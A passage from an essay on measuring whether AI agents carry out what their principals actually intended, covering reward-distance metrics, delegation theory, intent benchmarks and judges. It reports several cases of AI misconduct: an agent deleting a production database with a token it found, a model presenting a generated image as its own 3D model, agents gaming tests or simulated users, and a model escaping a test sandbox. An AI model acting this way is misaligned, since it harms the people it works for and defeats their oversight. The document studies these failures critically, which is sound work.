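The agent writes the even-handed draft, so its fidelity is 1. If the funder then requires every review to discuss the gap in the research, she will want the mixed draft, but the agent will write the pitch.

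Gleave and colleagues call their measure of the difference EPIC. It first removes rewards for intermediate progress that cancel out over a whole task, since these don't affect which course of action is best. A single choice of draft has none. It then calculates the correlation between the two sets of values and converts this to a distance:

distance = √((1 − correlation) ÷ 2)

Here the correlation is 0.5, so the distance is √(0.5 ÷ 2) = 0.5. If the agent valued the drafts at 20, 10 and 0, the distance would be 0, because only the scale would differ from hers. If it valued them at 0, 1 and 2, the reverse of her ranking, the distance would be 1.

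The distance depends on which options are compared. If we add a draft full of invented studies, and both the economist and the agent value that draft at −10, the distance drops from 0.5 to about 0.07, although they disagree about the pitch as much as before. Gleave and colleagues found that EPIC gave similar results across the sets of options they tried, but anyone who reports such a distance should still say which options it covers.

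Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that a small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to what is at stake. They propose a family of distances that ignore any difference between two reward functions that can't affect how they rank ways of acting in a given environment, then put both functions on the same scale and measure the gap. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rankings are the same. They prove that a small distance guarantees low worst-case regret, and that a large one means regret is high for some choice.

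Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments, EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, while a STARC distance calculated with the same kind of norm reached 0.856. In a more realistic robot-arm simulation, STARC ranked four altered reward functions in the expected order of closeness to the original. But the estimated distance to a function equivalent to the original was about 0.9 when it should have been 0, so the ranking was more trustworthy than the distances themselves.

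These distances help predict what an agent will do when circumstances change, which one good draft can't show. They don't measure the fidelity of the draft, because an agent can share the economist's preferences exactly and still misjudge which draft would satisfy them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders such measures from weak ones, which require only the best action to match, to strong ones, which require the whole structure of rewards to match. Scoring a single review is at the weak end.

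The strong measures also need much more information. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that, outside benchmarks, researchers can rarely compare a learned reward function with the true one. The economist has no list giving a value for every possible review, and an agent built on a language model usually doesn't have one either.

### When an imperfect agent is good enough

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) measures alignment and capability separately for groups of people who each have an agent. It scores an agent's alignment with its principal by putting both sets of preferences on a common scale and subtracting half the distance between them from 1. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.

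The paper defines an agent's capability as the share it obtains of the value available to it, given what the other agents do. The formula is nearly the same as the one for fidelity, but it uses the agent's own values and takes the worst the agent could do as the baseline. An agent that wants to write exciting pitches and always writes the most exciting one it can has a capability of 1, regardless of what the economist wanted.

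Two more measures describe how much the agents' preferences agree and how well they cooperate. Faithful agents can still fail to cooperate if, for example, the economist's agent and a co-author's agent both write the introduction and neither writes the methods section. Sourbut and colleagues prove that each of the four measures can be high or low regardless of the others. They also put an upper limit on how much the people can lose, and this limit rises with misalignment, individual mistakes and failures to cooperate. Even perfect scores on all four measures don't guarantee the best total outcome, because the agents may give some people's interests too much weight.

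In their simulations, alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. A record of past outcomes shows how much agents and people valued each one, but judging capability requires knowing what else the agents could have achieved. The fidelity formula has the same problem, since V(best) is usually the value of a result nobody has seen.

People hand over work despite these uncertainties, and often they are right to. If the baseline is the review the economist would have written herself, she gains by delegating whenever the expected score is positive, even before counting the time she saves. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out how much agreement delegation requires. They consider the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and its reach, meaning the options it has.

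They start with someone who would let an agent make any decision for her. If the agent shares her values, a theorem from Dorst and colleagues shows that this is rational exactly when she totally trusts its beliefs. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she also expects it to be at least that much.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the agent's values may differ from hers, she needs to agree with its preferences as well. If she learned exactly what the agent believes and values, and then preferred one act to another, the agent would have to prefer that act too. Otherwise, she would do better to choose for herself when deciding between those two acts. The proof assumes that both of them maximise expected value, that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the possible decisions include such a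 choice.

Much less agreement is enough for a limited range of decisions. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains, and she thinks the chance is 50%. Her agent will say either 60% or 40%. She believes that it always leans the right way but is too cautious, so when it says 60% it will certainly rain. If the ticket costs 45 cents, she would buy it herself and gain 5 cents on average. The agent would buy only when it will rain, and gain 27.5 cents on average. At 90 cents the agent never buys. She would disagree if she knew it had said 60%, but without the agent she wouldn't have bought either. Whatever the ticket costs, she expects to do at least as well by delegating as by deciding herself.

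Reach can matter even when beliefs and values are identical. In another example, Alice is given one of three boxes with known chances of gains and losses, and opens it if its expected payoff is at least zero. She makes 0.67 on average. Bob follows the same rule but also has access to two much better boxes, and averages 1.9. Even if he kept 1 for himself each time, against her wishes, she would still do better by using him. But greater reach can also hurt her if it exposes her to worse decisions than she would otherwise face.

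An agent that reads a thousand studies in an afternoon can cover more research than the economist can. She may be right to use it for her review even if it weighs a few studies differently than she would. The same agent might be a bad choice to negotiate her salary, where small differences between its values and hers could do her much more harm.

### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if V stays the same while someone uses it. Fixing V at the time of the instruction ensures this for one review, but the economist's valuation may drift over years of using the agent.

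Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the human's preferences change every round, as long as the assistant's actions don't affect the changes. They prove that without this condition, there are fundamental limits on learning to assist her well. The condition fails for an economist whose idea of a good review comes partly from her agent's reviews. However, their proof lets an adversary choose the preferences that make assisting her hardest, and an agent's real influence may cause less difficulty.

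V also has to put everything she cares about on one scale. She wants both the money and the panel's trust, and she may not be able to say how much of one would make up for losing some of the other. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises this problem for assistance games, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. An assistance game allows for doubt about which utility function a person has, but it assumes that she has one. If Berlin is right, there is no true utility function for the AI to discover.

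I think this objection limits the formula without making it useless. If one draft is worse than another for both the money and the trust, it is worse for her however she weighs the two. A tester could score the drafts on each aim separately and report a range. But when one draft is better for the money and another for the trust, the range may be too wide to show which draft is more faithful, and a single number would hide that.

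Finally, someone has to get the values from her, and decision theorists have a standard way to do this. They offer her a choice between the mixed draft for certain and a gamble that gives her the perfect draft with some probability and a blank page otherwise. If she finds the two equally attractive when that probability is 80%, the mixed draft is worth 0.8 to her. But few people could answer such a question precisely, and she might answer differently next week. There may also be no answer on points she hasn't decided.

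Small errors in these values can change which draft ranks first. If the mixed draft is worth 0.85 to her under the even-handed reading instead of 0.8, its expected value rises from 0.77 to 0.805, above the even-handed draft's 0.79. But an agent that used 0.8 and chose the even-handed draft would give her only 0.015 less in expected value. The pitch, at 0.44, is far behind either way. So rough values are often good enough to identify a bad choice, but not to show that an agent with a fidelity of 0.81 is better than one with 0.79.

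## Testing whether agents did what people meant

Any score for the economist's review depends on who judges what she wanted and how closely the review matches it. She can judge this herself, either when the review arrives or after she has had time to think. A tester can also ask an ordinary sensible person, an expert in her field or another AI model. These judges may well disagree about the same two-page review.

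### The principal when the work arrives

The simplest test is to give the economist the review and ask whether it is what she meant. She knows her purposes best, but a persuasive draft may change her memory of what she asked for.

She can guard against this by writing down what she wants before she sees the draft. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, similarly recommend that people who supervise agents record their own view before they see the agent's. This makes them less likely to adopt the agent's view unthinkingly and leaves a record for auditors. The economist would have to hide her note from the agent, since the test is whether it can work out her intent from the instruction and the rest of the application.

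Without a note, the economist's verdict shows only what she believes happened. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (AI and Society, July 2026) defines delegation fidelity entirely in terms of such beliefs, as how closely users think an AI's behaviour matched the terms they believe they set. Suppose the agent dropped every study that found job losses without telling her. If she thinks she got the even-handed survey she asked for, delegation fidelity is high although cognitive fidelity is low. She might also ask for ten studies, later misremember asking for twenty, and feel that the agent ignored her.

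The article argues that delegation fidelity depends on four things about a service: how well the user and the AI specify the terms, how well the AI's abilities suit the situation, how much of the AI's conduct users can see, and how easily they can recover from mistakes. It proposes a user Delegation Quality Index to measure the quality of this design, and leaves its validation to later research. A company might use the index to predict complaints and cancellations, which, according to the article, delegation fidelity should influence. Because the index measures a service's design, a service could score well and still give the economist the wrong review.

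### Simulated principals

Testers can also invent a principal and decide in advance what she wants. *UserBench* (2025) does this for travel planning. A simulated traveller has hidden preferences, and the agent chooses from a database of options. At first the traveller gives only basic facts about the trip and what she needs, such as a flight or a hotel. She hints at a preference when the agent asks about the right subject, or at random if the agent makes no progress for a fixed number of turns. For instance, a traveller who wants a direct flight might say that she hates running between gates.

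On average, the leading models of mid-2025 gave answers that satisfied all of a traveller's preferences only 20% of the time. Even the best models discovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. Those models are now several generations old, so the figures are better evidence of how hard the task is than of how well current agents do it.

An agent can also get the right result in a way its principal would object to. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests for this in negotiations over matters such as refunds, deposits and medical bills. The simulated principal sets a limit, such as the smallest refund she will take, and a higher amount that the agent may accept without asking. Offers in between need her approval. In 30% of the situations, she tightens her limit partway through. The benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, combines 252 situations with seven tactics by the other side,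 from lowball offers to instructions planted in messages, to make 1,764 scenarios.

Liu counts an episode as a faithful success if the agent reaches the correct outcome and breaches none of its main duties. The correct outcome is an agreement within the principal's limits if one is possible, and no agreement otherwise. The agent breaches a duty if it:

- agrees to terms worse than her current limit
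- accepts an offer or shares a document that needs her approval without getting it
- reveals her sensitive facts, the weaknesses in her bargaining position or her limit

Counting deals would give a very different picture:

| Agent | Episodes that ended in a deal | Faithful successes |
|---|---|---|
| Careful rule-based program | 82% | 92% |
| The same program, but it reveals the limit | 60% | 0% |
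| Program that accepts the first offer | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best of 17 language models | 82% | 75% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 70% | 40% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 44% | 6% |

The careful program has more faithful successes than deals because walking away is sometimes correct. Revealing the limit is costly because Liu scripted the other side to offer exactly that amount and then stop. In one episode, Gemma-4-26B-A4B asked for a $165 credit but got $145 after adding that its client would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least that amount.

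Across the 17 models, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach. Models that made more deals also tended to be more faithful, so counting deals would rank the models fairly well, but a principal couldn't use the count to judge whether her own deal was faithful. Liu tested only models with public weights, with extended reasoning off or set low, so the strongest commercial models may do better.

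A program can check these duties because the principal's limits are numbers and her secrets are distinctive pieces of text. The economist's wish to look impartial is neither, so a program can't check it in the same way.

Simulated people can also behave differently from real ones. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, agents succeeded in 61% of episodes with real people, 40% with one simulated customer and 73% with another. Some of the failures with real people were caused by the person or the test environment, and excluding those raises the success rate to 75%. That is a fairer measure of the agent's ability, though an agent that serves people should be able to handle some of their mistakes.

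Simulated users can also be too helpful. *ARGUS* (2026) finds that with ordinary simulators, the simulated user broke its script in 48% to 61% of the conversations in which the agent completed its task. Many of these users gave away key information too early or agreed to any compromise when the agent was struggling. The simulator that *ARGUS* proposes reduces the figure to 34%.

### The principal after reflection

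After facing the panel, the economist can recognise failures in the review that she missed on first reading, perhaps because someone asked about an important study it had left out. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on real conversations with Claude in which people's beliefs, values or actions came to fit reality less well, yet they rated the conversations favourably.

But her later judgment also depends on luck and on what she has come to want. If the pitch wins her the grant, she may decide that it was what she wanted all along, and if the even-handed survey fails to win it, she may blame an agent that did exactly what she meant. A tester should ask her separately whether the review was what she meant at the time and whether she would ask for the same thing again. The first question is the one that concerns fidelity, and her original note can help her answer it honestly.

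In Working Through AI's *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay about living safely with superintelligent AI, Juggins recommends collecting feedback at different times and from different people. An AI that learns only from what its user liked in the moment will plausibly learn to flatter her, so Juggins wants other people to review its actions much later as well. These reviewers are harder to flatter, but they have to guess what she meant. Waiting is also a problem for developers, because verdicts that take six months may describe a model they have already replaced.

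### A reasonable person

*Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, a July 2026 essay by Schneier and Raghavan, proposes judging agents by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. If you ask a friend to get you coffee, he pours you a cup or buys one. He doesn't bring a bag of raw beans or grab a stranger's cup, although you never told him not to. The Genie coefficient would measure the gap between what someone asked an agent to do and what it did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality.

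Schneier and Raghavan describe two ways an agent can behave like a genie, and an agent can do both in one task. The first, which they name after Dionysus, who granted King Midas's wish, is to take a request too literally. If you ask the agent to deal with spam calls, it might change your phone number. The second, which they name after the golem, the clay guardian of Jewish legend, is to get you what you wanted but do damage along the way. If you ask for a concert ticket, the agent might pose as millions of buyers and crowd everyone else out of the online queue.

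They exclude ordinary errors, such as giving the second quarter's figures when the user asked for the third's. They also exclude cases where an outsider tricks the agent.

#### The deleted database

An incident in April 2026 shows what the Genie coefficient would have to capture. A coding agent used by PocketOS, a rental management platform, came across mismatched credentials. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent fixed the mismatch by deleting a storage volume that held the company's live data and recent backups. It used an access token it had found, and the company hadn't realised that the token allowed this.

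PocketOS founder Jer Crane, writing as lifeof_jer, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the data with one command in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the agent's task as routine and says the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

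No reasonable person would think a routine request included wiping the company's data. The agent overreached, as did the agent that cancelled a stranger's place on the pilates waitlist. Recovering the data reduced the harm, but the deletion was still not what the company meant.

Why the agent did it is less clear. When Crane asked, it wrote a confession that listed the safety rules it had broken, but The Verge advises scepticism about details from the chatbot itself. If the agent believed that the volume held nothing of value, it arguably made an ordinary error, which Schneier and Raghavan want to leave out. Testers may have trouble identifying such errors because they depend on what the agent believed, while the rest of the test needs only the request and the agent's actions.

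Crane also blamed Railway, the company's cloud provider. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Railway's system wiped the backups along with the main database. The same model would have done far less harm with a token that couldn't delete anything. For this reason, Schneier and Raghavan want to score the model together with its harness, the ordinary software that gives it tools and limits how it can use them.

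#### How a Genie benchmark would work

A tester could turn the incident into a test by copying a company's systems, leaving a powerful token in a file, and giving the agent a routine task that it can't finish because the credentials don't match. The copy has to include real tools that the agent can misuse, since testers can't learn whether an agent would delete something if it has no way to do so. Schneier and Raghavan also want some tasks that nobody can complete honestly. The agent should be isolated from real systems during these tests, but isolation can fail, as OpenAI discovered in July when a model broke out of its hacking test.

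Each test task should offer the agent an option that arguably satisfies the request but that a reasonable person would reject. Testers could also give the same request in several contexts that call for different actions. Different kinds of work need different tests because agents can fail in different ways. A coding agent might fake the results of its checks, while a legal agent might write a contract that includes the terms the client asked for but commits her to something she will regret.

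Schneier and Raghavan want to score agents on their worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would do. Suppose one agent reformats a whole report ten times when asked to fix a heading, and another deletes a database once. Counting failures makes the first agent look ten times worse. With made-up harm weights of 1 for each reformatting and 1,000 for the deletion, the second looks a hundred times worse. When agents are scored on their worst behaviour, 99 good runs also can't make up for a deletion in the hundredth. But testers would have to run every agent equally often, because more runs give an agent more chances to do something terrible.

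Evaluators would report over-literal and over-reaching failures separately and together, and vary the harness to learn which limits work. They would also have to check that the agent does the job, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by refusing, stalling or asking endless questions.

In the economist's case, a reasonable person is only partly useful as a judge. Anyone sensible would reject a review with invented studies, but both of her drafts are reasonable responses to what she typed. The Genie coefficient would show whether the agent chose a reasonable reading of her request, but not whether it chose the one she meant. The score could also depend on which people the testers ask, since Schneier and Raghavan accept that misunderstandings are more likely between people of different ages, cultures and backgrounds.

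#### Whether anyone was already measuring intent

In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, a second essay from that July, Schneier and Raghavan write that nothing scores whether a system does what you meant. *The Genie Problem* (2026), an EHO Musings newsletter article about their proposal, replies that people have been discussing intent and trying to measure it since ChatGPT appeared.

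The newsletter has a point, because *UserBench* scored agents on unstated preferences a year before the essays. In their earlier essay, Schneier and Raghavan themselves mention tests of reward hacking and of erratic customer-service agents, and complain more narrowly that nothing ties this research together. That complaint is fair, because *UserBench* can show that an agent missed a traveller's preference for direct flights, but not whether it would hack an airline to get her a seat.

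EHO Musings also argues that the problem is too much authority with nobody watching, and that people who specify only a result shouldn't be surprised by the agent's method. The newsletter would rather test whether an agent seeks approval before it takes a consequential step. PocketOS's agent would fail this test, and nobody would have to decide what the company's request meant. Liu's benchmark already runs a similar test for offers that need approval, but its principal has said which offers those are. The newsletter concedes that it is hard to separate consequential steps from harmless ones. An agent could also pass the test and still write the economist the wrong review.

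Nobody has built the Genie benchmark yet. Its makers would need a way to determine what reasonable people take a request to mean, a rule for requests they disagree on, and a scale of harm that covers both a deleted database and a misleading contract. They could also apply the idea of changing the context to work like the economist's. An agent would receive her instruction twice, once with an application that suggests she wants a survey and once with an application that suggests she wants a pitch. This would show whether the agent writes a survey whenever a request contains the word "review".

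### Experts and people standing in for the client

Large tests of professional work usually rely on judges who know the trade. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's summary, the benchmark has 240 projects from 23 fields, such as architecture, data analysis and game development. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered, by the standard of what a paying client would accept. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

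When the index came out, the best agent scored 2.5%. A 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Using Anthropic's figures, Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November, about twice the rate of GPT-6 Astra.

The automation rate depends on both fidelity and skill. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's design looked unprofessional because its prongs were crude and rounded, which is a failure of skill. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model and then supplied an attractive picture from an image generator as though it showed the model. Presenting the picture this way was a failure of fidelity, because no client would intend it.

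The evaluators also have only the brief and the professional's version to work from, so they can't know whether the client privately hoped for something else.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoided some of this guesswork by testing models on its own work. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards used for a colleague's work (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee. These scores aren't comparable with the Remote Labor Index's automation rate, because Epoch AI can give partial marks for an unfinished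 task, while the index gives none for a project the client would reject.

An expert can spot errors in the economist's review that she would miss, such as a misreported estimate. But an expert also has opinions about what a good review contains. A second economist who values interviews with employers might mark the draft down for leaving them out, even though the first economist wanted them left out.

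### Models as judges, and other wrong verdicts

Experts are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. It is an agent that opens both versions of a project in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted its threshold so that it matched human evaluators on four earlier models, then tried it on two new ones:

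| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost correctly, so it can still help track relative progress. Its scores were too high because it shares the weaknesses of the agents it grades. A judge has to open the 3D model and inspect its shape to catch the fake bathroom picture, but agents are still bad at operating 3D software.

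*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that models also agree with people less about how an agent worked than about whether it succeeded. This is a serious weakness when models judge golem-like behaviour, because that judgment depends entirely on how the agent worked.

Many benchmarks use a simpler judge, a short program that checks for a particular answer or final state. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five such benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 23 of those verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its work, including one run where the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations. In the other seven, the task was broken. One task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

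Error rates ranged from zero in 24 verdicts on one benchmark to more than a fifth on two others. Dong and colleagues had two language models and two groups of people review the verdicts. On the 104 runs that all four reviewed, their estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Without screenshots, the models missed many of the solutions they had earlier identified as wrongly rejected by a checker. One model found only 8 of 14, and the other found 6 of 10.

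*VeriCUA* (2026) found similar mistakes using an automated judge that explores the computer to check an agent's work. On OSWorld, one of the same benchmarks, the judge passed 28 runs that the benchmark's own checker had failed. The checker was wrong in about 18 of them.

Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their audit can't show how often a benchmark passes bad work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* gives some indication. An expert rechecked 30 runs that human annotators had counted as successes in another benchmark, and rejected eight. In one, the agent was supposed to find a picture of a desktop screen but chose a phone screenshot of a mattress.

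Suppose an agent passes 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. If the benchmark wrongly rejects good work as often as Dong and colleagues found, about 4 of the 40 failures are actually successes, and the true score is 64. If 8 in 30 of the passes are also wrong, 16 of them are actually failures, and the true score drops to 48. Both rates come from small samples of particular runs, so they aren't a sound basis for correcting real scores. But errors of this size are larger than many of the gaps between competing models' scores.

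Rejecting good work is a particular problem for measuring fidelity. A checker that accepts only one route to a goal tests whether the agent did the job the way the test's designer would have. Such a checker could fail the economist's agent for finding the same studies in a different database.

### Training towards the score

Schneier and Raghavan want AI companies to compete on the Genie coefficient, as they do on other benchmarks. Researchers already train agents to work with users who leave things unsaid. *InfoPO* (2026) describes one such training method and reports results on a collection of eight environments. In some, the agent plans trips with missing information or asks questions to find out what a vague request means. Such training could teach an agent to ask the economist about emphasis before it starts writing.

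Training against a simulated user could also teach the agent to exploit the test. If the simulated user accepts any compromise when the agent struggles, the agent can do well by struggling. *ARGUS* warns that training on task success alone could reward this behaviour, which would be reward hacking. In *UserBench*, the traveller reveals a preference when the agent makes no progress, so an agent with no penalty for waiting could learn to stall until she had told it everything. One of the eight environments in *InfoPO* rewards the agent for persuading someone to adopt a chosen position, and the agent might also use that skill to persuade its own principal to accept the wrong draft.

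Mitchell and colleagues describe how training on human approval could go wrong. Someone who approves an agent's plans all day gets tired and starts to accept whatever sounds fluent. If developers treat these approvals as evidence of success, training favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. People then examine the agent's work even less, so their approvals become worse evidence. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop that could arise without anyone intending it. The research they cite supports parts of the loop, such as people's preference for models that agree with them, more than the whole.

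They recommend checking approvals against independent measures of how carefully people are reviewing. Developers could also keep some judges out of training. If an agent's scores from the simulated travellers it trained on keep rising but real principals are no happier when asked months later, the agent has probably just learned to score well in the simulation.

### When the principal cannot judge the work

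The economist can judge a literature review because she knows the literature. If she asks an agent for a statistical analysis she can't follow, her approval means much less, because she can't tell whether the analysis answers her question or a similar but easier one.

Juggins suggests that people should judge work too advanced for them at a level of abstraction they understand. In the essay's main example, Alice runs a company whose research is far beyond her understanding. Bob, her superintelligent assistant, builds models and demonstrations that show how the research will affect things she understands, and she uses these to make decisions. Juggins compares her to a shopper who couldn't make the products she uses but can often tell when one doesn't work.

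The essay also mentions a comedy sketch in which clients insist that an expert draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in transparent ink. The clients understand their goal but barely discuss it, and instead argue about lines, which they don't understand. The economist might make the same mistake if she tried to check her agent's code. She would do better to ask what the analysis implies for a shop with five employees. Or she could have the agent run the analysis on made-up data in which she has chosen the effect of the minimum wage, and see whether it finds that effect.

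But the agent also writes the explanation that a person uses to judge its work, and it may leave out whatever would have made her object. In the essay, Juggins has AIs built by a different company check Bob's plans and question him about his intentions. Juggins assumes that researchers have solved the main technical problems, and concedes that a person wouldn't catch a superintelligent AI that meant to deceive her, so other AIs would have to. For today's agents, a second model can at least look for omissions, though it may make the same mistakes as the first.

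Juggins's method also relies on Alice's judgement staying sound, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents weakens it. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's observation in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when it fails. Studies they cite suggest something similar is happening with AI. Experienced programmers assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code which passes its tests is correct. Other users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy.

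They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. However, much of their evidence comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation, and some is workers' own accounts. This evidence makes the worry credible but does not show how fast judgement declines or whether practice restores it.

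If they are right, judging at a higher level of abstraction could eventually make people worse at it. Each year that the economist reads only explanations, she gets less practice with the details she needs to recognize a misleading one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do some of the work without AI, so she might write one review a year herself.

They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person notices. If someone changes ten estimates in the economist's drafts and she catches nine, her approval of the next draft is good evidence that its figures are right, but if she catches three, it is weak evidence. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes. Planting wrong estimates also tests only whether she notices factual errors. To test whether she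 would notice a departure from her intent, the tester would have to plant something subtler, such as a closing paragraph that turns her even-handed survey into a pitch.

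## Why intellectual tasks are hard to specify

The economist could try to prevent a misreading by writing a longer instruction. Suppose she spends half an hour on one that asks for an even-handed two-page survey, forbids invented studies and describes the panel. That rules out the pitch and many other drafts she wouldn't want, but she will still leave things out, for four reasons.

She can't put some of her knowledge into words. After fifteen years of reading studies of the minimum wage, she can usually tell within minutes which ones to trust. She notices an odd choice of comparison state, or the absence of a table that careful authors would include. If someone asked for her rule, she would say something like "good data and a sensible comparison", but anyone who wrote a bad study would claim to have both. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. "We can know more than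 we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966).

She has other standards that she can apply only when she reads a draft. She wants the review to sound confident without being pushy, but can't say in advance which sentences would be too pushy. An agent could learn something about how she judges studies from her old reviews, but someone has to write this review's ending and show it to her to find out whether it is pushy.

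She also forgets that the agent lacks some of her context. Everyone in her department knows that the funder rejected two applications last year because they relied on a faulty data set. She could explain this in one sentence, but she would never need to tell a colleague, so it doesn't occur to her to tell the agent.

She has also never considered some of the trade-offs. Two pages are too short to explain why the studies disagree and also cover evidence from other countries. She wants both and hasn't noticed that they compete, so her intention is still partial on this point. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software written by agents, gives a business example: a company may not realise that it wants a person to approve large refunds until an agent has paid out its first four-figure one.

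The main benefit of another half-hour of writing is that she might remember to mention the faulty data set. She still wouldn't have words for her sense of which studies to trust, and the agent would learn more from her judgments of ten particular studies. She could tell from a sample paragraph whether the tone is right, and an outline with word counts would make her choose between the explanation and the foreign evidence. The simulated travellers in *UserBench* are easier to serve than she is because their preferences are fixed in advance.

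### Writing for a colleague and writing for an AI

People who use agents a lot already write differently for them. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 software engineers, researchers and designers to imagine they were managing a new team member. Each chose a project that would take a few months and wrote two specifications for it, one for a human colleague and one for an AI running the latest models. They had 20 minutes for each, and the order varied. Participants then explained in interviews why their two specifications differed.

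Participants' specifications averaged 346 words for an AI and 175 for a colleague. They gave colleagues what the researchers call a compass, meaning a goal, some reasons to care about it and plenty of freedom in how to reach it. Their instructions to the AI were more restrictive. All 16 participants prescribed the form of the output in detail, and half listed the sources the AI should use. Many also set rules about when it should stop and report. One participant, who was planning a literature review much like the economist's, told the AI to wait for her approval of its search criteria before searching.

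The participants said they expected a colleague to work out what they meant. One feared that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. Another, who was planning a home renovation, named the city offices the AI should consult. He wouldn't do that for a person, because he wouldn't hire anyone who didn't already know to go to the planning department.

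Interviews with 16 people can reveal strategies and the reasons behind them, but not how common they are. All of the participants came from the researchers' own institution and had extensive experience with AI tools. Nobody ran the specifications, so the study can't show that the AI needed step-by-step instructions or would have done better with them. The participants described their beliefs about AI when the newest models included Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. Petridis and colleagues expect some of the need for such instructions to fade as models get better at inferring intent.

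They expect other difficulties to last, and one of their findings suggests why. Participants said that their specifications felt complete, but this is weak evidence that nothing was missing, because writers can't notice the absence of context they have forgotten. Some of the same participants also said that people often begin a project without a clear picture of what they want.

Petridis and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI agent should start with a rough draft, such as a list of themes or one finished paragraph, so that people can recognise what they want instead of having to describe it. They also suggest a test run, in which the agent would carry out the whole review with only a few papers. The economist might then discover that it can't open the journals she relies on. She might also become attached to an early draft. They suggest that the agent point out alternatives, which would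 help, though the alternatives also come from the agent.

### The database that stopped storing data

Even software, which looks easier to specify than a review because programs can test it, can pass its tests without doing what was intended. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. A shop might use one to save each customer's address under a customer number. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program kept only the number that generated the pattern and recalculated each value on request.

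Krentsel and colleagues trace the failure to two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, and Krentsel and colleagues admit they hadn't thought to. The model gap is the difference between the conditions developers assume and those the software actually runs under. "Model" here means a picture of the environment, not an AI model. The tests relied on predictable values, but no formula can reproduce a real customer's address.

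Closing one gap would have left the other open. Random test values would have prevented this trick, but the requirement would still have been missing, and the agent might have found another way around it. If the developers had written the requirement down but kept the predictable values, the tests couldn't have distinguished a store that kept the data from one that recalculated it. A mathematical proof that the program met its written requirements under the assumed conditions would have had the same two weaknesses.

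Sometimes a requirement gap alone is enough to make the output differ from what the person intended. In another case that Krentsel and colleagues describe, an optimiser had to balance work among the specialised parts of an AI model, and it improved its score by sending some of them no work. An agent can also widen the gap by inventing a requirement, such as deleting every entry older than thirty days when nobody wanted that.

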